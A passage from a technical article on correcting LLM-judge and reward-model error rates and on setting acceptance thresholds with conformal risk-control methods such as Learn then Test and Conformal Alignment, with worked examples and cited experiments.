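The ranges usually come from the same human labels. The method first treats every error rate as equally likely, then updates on the labelled responses and keeps the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 14 of 100 harmless responses, the method takes its false alarm rate to be between about 11% and 19%. More labels make the range narrower.

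Assuming that the error rate lies within a range adds some bias but reduces random variation. If the true rate lies outside that range, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many verdicts the operator adds. When failures are rare, it is especially important to estimate the false alarm rate accurately. We calculate, using a formula that Shen and colleagues derive for small errors, that when 2.45% of responses are harmful, an error of 1 percentage point in the false alarm rate causes about 40 times as much bias as the same error in the detection rate.

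Shen and colleagues tested the method on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. It reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, roughly the same improvement as having 10% more labels. Another version groups responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. It reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. The proofs cover error rates fixed in advance, but the practical version calculates ranges for them from the same labels that the estimate uses, so the evidence for that version comes from these experiments.

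### Reusing labels for another policy

Operators may want to label responses from one policy and use the measured error rates for later ones. This works with Rogan–Gladen if t and f stay the same, even if p changes. Suppose the labels come from the policy in the first section, and a better policy writes acceptable responses 80% of the time. The reward model accepts 76% of the new responses. Rogan–Gladen gives (76 − 20)/70, or 80%. PPI subtracts the old overcount of 2 points and gives 74%, and PPI++ with the old λ gives 70%.

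In simulations, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* varied the true share in the calibration set from 25% to 75% while keeping it at 50% in the test set. Only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can also reuse labels if λ is set to 1/(t − f). In the example, λ is 1.43 and the estimate is 60 + 1.43 × 14, or 80%. But PPI++ with that weight is the same as Rogan–Gladen, so it is just as unstable.

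If t and f differ between the two policies, the error in the reused estimate is

(p × change in t + (1 − p) × change in f) / (t − f).

Fiedler measured these changes on exam questions with known answers. The judge saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Mistral Large approved 99% of the correct responses from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. The table shows the estimates of each model's accuracy, with 95% intervals for the difference in percentage points in brackets.

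| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 77% | 72% | +5 |
| Judge's approvals, uncorrected | 70% | 83% | −13 (−17 to −8) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24% | 58% | −33 (−49 to −19) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels, twice as many in total | 58% | 58% | 0 (−64 to +53) |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total as the shared set | 81% | 66% | +15 (+6 to +24) |

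Reusing Qwen's labels made the comparison much less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. The better model appeared to be the worse one, and the interval did not show that anything was wrong. The estimate for Gemma 3 was 52 points too low, while the formula predicts an error of about 46 points. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting t − f separately for each policy and checking whether the values differ. This check isn't enough. On maths, the interval for the difference included zero for both judges, but Rogan–Gladen with reused labels still put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, although the models' true accuracies were within 0.3 points. The check also requires labelled responses from every policy, which removes much of the saving.

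### When the error rates describe other responses

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the reward model makes errors at the same rates on the responses being evaluated as on the calibration set. Best-of-N breaks this assumption because it selects responses for their high scores. Suppose a policy can't write an acceptable response to any of a set of prompts, and the reward model wrongly accepts 5% of its responses to each prompt (f = 5%). The reward model then accepts the best of 32 responses 81% of the time. An operator who measured f as 5% and t as 90% on single responses would estimate that (81 − 5)/85, or 89%, of the selected responses are acceptable, although none are. We calculated this example from the formula. The studies above did not test best-of-N.

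Training the policy on the reward model's verdicts causes a similar failure. In the earlier example, making accepted responses ten times as likely relative to rejected ones raised f from 20% to 71% and the acceptance rate to 94%. With the old error rates, the corrected share of acceptable responses is 106%. If we capped this estimate at 100%, we would miss the warning and conclude that a policy with 17% unacceptable responses is perfect. An estimate far outside 0% to 100% is strong evidence that the old error rates no longer apply, but they can also be wrong when the estimate falls within that range.

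A different mix of prompts can change f, the share of unacceptable responses that the reward model accepts, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the reward model accepts 10% of unacceptable poems and 40% of unacceptable medical answers. If half of the unacceptable responses are poems and half are medical answers, f is 25%. If 80% are medical answers, f is 34%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests estimating the error rates separately for groups of responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. This accounts only for differences the operator has thought to measure, and each group needs enough labels.

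A more reliable approach is to label a random sample of the responses that the estimate is about. For best-of-N, this means running the whole procedure on a random sample of prompts and asking people to label the winning responses. The operator can then apply PPI++ to the verdicts on them. If N, the policy or the mix of prompts changes, the operator needs a new sample.

### Errors in the human labels

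All these methods treat the human label as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates calculated from imperfect labels measure agreement with the labellers, not correctness.

Errors in the human labels matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 2.45% of responses are harmful, the judge is perfect, and people recognise every harmful response but wrongly mark 2% of harmless ones as harmful. People then label 4.4% of responses harmful, and the judge appears to miss 44% of them. By our calculation, the Rogan–Gladen correction raises the judge's correct figure of 2.45% to 4.4%. PPI also gives 4.4%, because it corrects the judge towards the human count.

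The paper shows how to remove this distortion if the operator knows the labellers' error rates and the judge's errors are independent of the labellers' errors among responses of the same true quality. The second condition is doubtful for a reward model trained on human choices, because the model may have learned the labellers' mistakes.

### A deployed judge that reported no failures

*Catching One in Five* examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model assessed each test conversation, and a separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found in the transcripts (95% interval: 6% to 55%). The gate passed every conversation in a batch of 100, in which the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

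The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct an estimated failure rate when the gate flags no conversations. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations flagged, so its estimate is then zero or negative, however many failures the gate misses. Otherwise, the estimate depends on the false-alarm rate. If a gate flags 10% of conversations and catches 18% to 22% of failures, the formula gives a failure rate of 45% to 56% with no false alarms, but 29% to 38% with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

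The researchers call these corrected figures illustrative because they never measured the rate of false alarms. They also based the catch rate on kinds of problem, while the formula requires the share of individual failures that the gate catches. The data come from one system, and the test conversations contained more long, complicated orders than ordinary traffic would.

The low catch rate is also a poor measure of how well the language model recognises problems, because the gate didn't use the model's scores or notes. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, 113 came with a low score for "brand voice", because the scoring form had no suitable category. Connecting the notes to the gate might therefore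 catch many more problems without a better judge, although the researchers haven't tested this.

Human reviewers also missed problems. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. A human count of zero would still have been more informative than a zero from the gate. If reviewers who miss nothing read 100 randomly chosen conversations and find no defects, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of conversations contain one. If the reviewers notice only half of the defective conversations, that limit rises to about 6%.

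## Setting the acceptance threshold from human labels

An operator can also use the human labels that correct a reliability estimate to decide which responses the system accepts. They rank responses by score, without assuming that zero means "just acceptable", and look for a threshold above which people label few responses unacceptable. Rho and Lee also raise the threshold above zero, but they calculate it from the reward model's own verdicts.

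### Testing one threshold

Suppose an operator wants at most 5% of accepted responses to be unacceptable. The procedure is as follows:

1. The operator fixes N and a threshold.
2. The operator runs the whole system, with that N, on a random sample of the prompts that users send.
3. People label the responses that the system accepts.
4. The operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the unacceptable share of accepted responses.
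5. If the bound is at most 5%, the operator keeps the threshold. Otherwise, the operator tries a stricter one.

People label the responses that best-of-N returns, so the result includes the extra errors that selection causes. Each prompt should appear only once, since several responses to one prompt tend to share errors.

If the true unacceptable share is q, then n accepted responses contain no failures with probability (1 − q)^n. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

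q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

We calculate that the bound is about 5% after 59 accepted responses without a failure, and about 1% after 300. If people find one failure, the operator needs 93 accepted responses in total to bring the bound down to 5%, or 124 if they find two.

We can apply this to the film-review experiment if we treat the sentiment classifier's labels as human ones. Best-of-32 with the sign rule accepted 1,749 responses, of which 210 were unacceptable, so the upper bound on the share of accepted responses that are unacceptable is about 13%. The guardrail, with its raised thresholds, accepted 1,116, of which 63 were unacceptable, so its bound is about 7%. An operator with a 10% target could keep the guardrail but not the sign rule.

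### Testing many thresholds on the same labels

With best-of-N, labeling the highest-scoring response to each prompt is enough to test every threshold, because the threshold determines only whether the system returns that response. If a system instead stops at the first response it accepts, changing the threshold can change which response it returns, and each of these responses needs its own label.

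Testing more thresholds raises the chance that an inadequate one passes by luck. Suppose four thresholds accept 59, 93, 124 and 153 of the labelled responses, and the true share of unacceptable responses among those accepted is just above 5% at all four. Each threshold has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing, but we calculate that at least one passes about 11% of the time.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, correct for this in a general method for tuning prediction systems. For a reward model, it works as follows:

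1. The operator lists the candidate thresholds and chooses a target α and an error allowance δ, such as 5% each.
2. For each threshold, the operator calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing so few failures among the accepted responses if the true share were exactly α.
3. The operator applies a correction that keeps the probability of passing any inadequate threshold at or below δ.
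4. The operator uses one of the thresholds that pass, usually the most lenient.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of the accepted responses are unacceptable. This holds no matter how inaccurate the reward model is.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. We calculated how many accepted responses, with no failures among them, a threshold then needs when δ is 5%. The table shows the results.

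| Thresholds tested | Target of 5% | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 104 | 528 |
| 100 | 149 | 757 |

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which studies when language models should withhold answers to reasoning problems, gives a similar figure. With ten thresholds, a 10% target and a δ of 10%, it requires 44 accepted examples even when none of them is wrong. We calculate that 22 would be enough with one threshold.

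Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The operator tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first one that fails. An inadequate threshold can pass only if the first inadequate one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ. But if the first threshold tested is very strict, it may accept too few labelled responses to pass even if all of them are labelled acceptable, and the search would end immediately. The sequence should therefore start at a threshold that accepts enough responses, which the operator can find from the scores without looking at the labels.

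Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier that could decline to answer. They used 5,000 labelled images to choose among 1,001 thresholds, with a target error of 15% and a δ of 10%, and excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. Across their experiments, fixed-sequence testing was much better than Bonferroni at finding usable settings. In another experiment, which limited two kinds of error at once, a related correction exceeded the limits in 10% of random splits of the data, the most its δ allowed.

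Later work applies similar guarantees to language models. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two such methods. COIN uses upper confidence bounds on the error among accepted answers, while LEC uses a constraint on averages that permits more lenient thresholds. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a system decides when to trust each of several language-model judges, with a guarantee on how often the verdicts match human judgments.

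In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge searches the web when it is uncertain and passes the case to a person if it is still uncertain. The method limits the share of wrong verdicts among those the judge gives. This limit counts wrong rejections and wrong acceptances together, so on hard prompts a judge can meet it even when most of the responses it accepts are unacceptable. For example, if a judge correctly rejects 900 responses and wrongly accepts 100, only 10% of its verdicts are wrong, but every response it accepts is unacceptable.

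### Three promises that sound alike

A promise of "at most 5% bad responses" can refer to all prompts, to accepted responses, or to each individual prompt. The table shows the film-review results under each meaning.

| What the limit covers | Best-of-32 with the sign rule | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses returned, as a share of all prompts | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Unacceptable responses, as a share of accepted responses | 12.0% | 5.6% |
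| Unacceptable responses, as a share of those accepted for one particular prompt | Unknown | Unknown |

A system that rarely answers can meet a limit on the share of all prompts that get an unacceptable response. If it answers 20 of 1,000 prompts and all 20 answers are unacceptable, that share is only 2%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends this kind of limit for operators who must keep total harm within a fixed amount. If the system should act only on low-risk cases, the paper recommends limiting the share of accepted responses that are unacceptable. A user deciding whether to trust an answer also needs this second limit.

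*Learn then Test*, used as above, limits the unacceptable share of accepted responses but gives no guarantee for any particular prompt. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 responses, including 60 about drug doses, and 50 of those 60 are unacceptable. If all the others are acceptable, the system meets a 5% limit even though 83% of its accepted drug-dose answers are unacceptable.

An operator would need at least 59 accepted and labelled responses to a single prompt to establish a 5% limit for it, and the result wouldn't apply to the next prompt. A more practical approach is to set limits for groups of prompts, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does. With ten groups and the Bonferroni correction, each group would need at least 104 accepted responses without a failure, or 1,040 in total.

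### Accepting responses in batches

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, set the threshold separately for each batch of new responses. They start with prompts whose responses already have labels, and use some of them to train a predictor of whether a response is acceptable. An operator could use the reward model's score as the prediction instead. The remaining labelled responses form the calibration set, and the method continues as follows:

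1. For each new response, the operator counts the unacceptable responses in the calibration set that score at least as high.
2. The operator adds 1 to this count and divides by the size of the calibration set plus 1. The result is the response's p-value.
3. The operator sorts the p-values of the m new responses and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m.
4. The system accepts the k responses with the smallest p-values.

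Suppose the calibration set has 999 responses, and nine unacceptable ones score at least as high as a particular new response. The new response's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1%. In a batch of 500 new responses with a 5% target, the system is certain to accept this one if at least 100 have p-values of 1% or less. At most about 1% of the batch, or five responses, should be unacceptable and score this high, which meets the target because five is 5% of 100.

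The method keeps the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted responses that are unacceptable, at or below α. The average is over repeated calibration sets and batches, and a batch with no acceptances counts as zero. If the policy can't write an acceptable response to any of the prompts, a method with a 5% target may still accept something in up to 5% of batches, and every response it accepts will be unacceptable. *Learn then Test* would pass no threshold in this case, because every accepted response in the labelled sample would be a failure.

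Gui, Jin and Ren tested the method on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with batches of 500 answers from two language models. Over 500 repetitions, the average error stayed within the target. For a 5% target, they also tried accepting every answer that the language model gave at least a 95% probability of being correct, and they used corresponding cut-offs for other targets. The error then exceeded the targets, and this rule accepted fewer of the correct answers. As with the sign rule, the threshold was based on a meaning that the numbers didn't have.

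They found that a few hundred labelled examples were usually enough, but a strict target needs more. Their smallest dataset had 100 examples, of which 30 were left for calibration, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/31. By our calculation, with a 5% target, the system could accept answers only if at least 323 of the 500 new answers outscored every incorrect answer in the calibration set. With 600 calibration examples, 17 would be enough.

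### Limiting the worst responses

A yes-or-no label treats a mildly rude response and a violent threat as equally bad. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead limit how harmful the worst responses are. One of their measures is the average human harm rating over, for example, the worst 10% of prompts. The method works as follows:

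1. The policy generates a set of candidate responses to each calibration prompt, and people rate the harm of every candidate.
2. For each threshold, the operator keeps the candidates whose machine harm score is below it and records the worst human rating among them. If no candidate remains, the system declines to answer and the harm is zero.
3. The operator averages the highest 10% of these recorded ratings and adds a margin for sampling error.
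4. The operator chooses the most lenient threshold at which this total is within the limit, provided that it is also within the limit at every stricter threshold.

Since the limit applies to the worst remaining candidate, the system can return any candidate that remains, including the one that best-of-N would pick. Applying the limit this way requires far more labels than rating one winner per prompt. But raising the harm threshold can only add candidates, so the risk never falls as the threshold rises. The operator can therefore search many thresholds without dividing δ among them.

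The limit covers all prompts, including refused ones, which count as zero harm. If a system answers only 5% of prompts and every answer has a harm rating of 0.5, the average over the worst 10% of prompts is 0.25. The system would meet a limit of 0.25 even though every answer it gives is harmful.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from a dataset designed to provoke toxic text, with responses from LLaMA 2 7B. They set the threshold on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, where the measured risk stayed within the limit. An existing toxicity classifier, not people, supplied the "human" ratings, and versions of it retrained on biased data supplied the machine scores. The experiment therefore tests the statistics but not whether the method works with real raters. The main version's guarantee is only approximate for small samples. Two alternative versions have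 guarantees that hold for samples of any size, but they set stricter thresholds.

### What a weak reward model costs

These guarantees hold even if the reward model is poor, but the system then has to reject more acceptable responses. The table shows our calculation for a system in which 20% of winners are unacceptable and the operator wants at most 5% of accepted responses to be unacceptable. We assumed that the scores of acceptable and unacceptable winners follow normal distributions with the same spread, and we left out the extra margin needed when labels are limited.

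| Chance that an acceptable winner outscores an unacceptable one | Acceptable winners accepted | All winners rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 17% |
| 92% | 86% | 27% |
| 76% | 30% | 75% |
| 64% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

All four systems meet the 5% limit, but the last one accepts too few responses to be useful. The operator would have to run it on about 14,000 prompts to get 59 accepted responses. If the scores had no relation to quality, 20% of the accepted responses would be unacceptable at every threshold, and the system could meet the limit only by rejecting everything.

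Even a perfect reward model has to reject some responses. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share μ of responses is unacceptable and the target α is lower, the system must reject at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

The minimum rejection rate assumes that the system rejects only unacceptable responses. For the film-review guardrail, about 20% of winners were unacceptable, so reaching its 5.6% error rate required rejecting at least 15% of all winners, and the guardrail rejected 44%. On hard prompts where only 1% of winners are acceptable, a 5% target would require rejecting about 99%, so the operator would do better to improve the policy.

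The trivia experiment shows the same drawback. With a 5% target, *Conformal Alignment* accepted about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from OPT-13B, an older and weaker model. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, so by Kotte's formula the method would have needed to reject only 47% of its answers if the score were perfect. Most of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of telling OPT's right answers from its wrong ones.

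### When future prompts differ

The guarantees hold only if the calibration prompts are representative of future ones. A change in the prompts, N, the policy or the reward model requires new labels, as it does for corrected estimates.

Kotte transferred thresholds between datasets in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target. With the transferred threshold, the error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each labelled answer also failed in 14, although this worked much better when the data changed gradually. Stable accuracy is not enough reason to keep a threshold. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* points out that a model can remain good at solving problems on a new dataset while the old threshold lets through too many of its wrong answers.

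*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adapts *Conformal Alignment* to prompts that arrive one at a time and updates the calibration set as feedback comes in. An operator can also label a random sample of recent accepted responses at regular intervals and repeat the test, but must correct for the repeated testing.

### When the human labels are wrong

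The guarantees limit the rate of failures as the labellers judge them. Random labelling mistakes usually make the system stricter, because most accepted responses are acceptable, so a mistake is more likely to create a false failure than to hide a real one. If 5% of accepted responses are unacceptable and labellers get 10% of labels wrong at random, they will mark 14% of accepted responses as unacceptable.

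*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters a model's claims about images, tested the effect of labeling errors by reversing 15% of the calibration labels at random. The system's abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%, while its measured error fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026), which applies a similar method to judges that compare two responses, found that many of its systems accepted almost no verdicts when 20% of labels were reversed.

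Automatic labels can also be too strict. In the trivia experiment, one question asked for the name of the club in the film *Cabaret*. The model answered "Kit Kat Klub", but the automatic comparison marked this wrong because the reference answer was "KitKat".

Consistent leniency is more dangerous because failures labellers miss make the bound too low. If labellers never check dates, 300 accepted responses without a recorded failure are no evidence that the dates are correct. A reward model trained on similar people's choices may miss the same errors, so raising its threshold won't necessarily remove them. More labels from the same people would tighten the bound without revealing the problem. To find it, the operator needs a stricter check, such as having experts verify the facts in a random sample of accepted responses.
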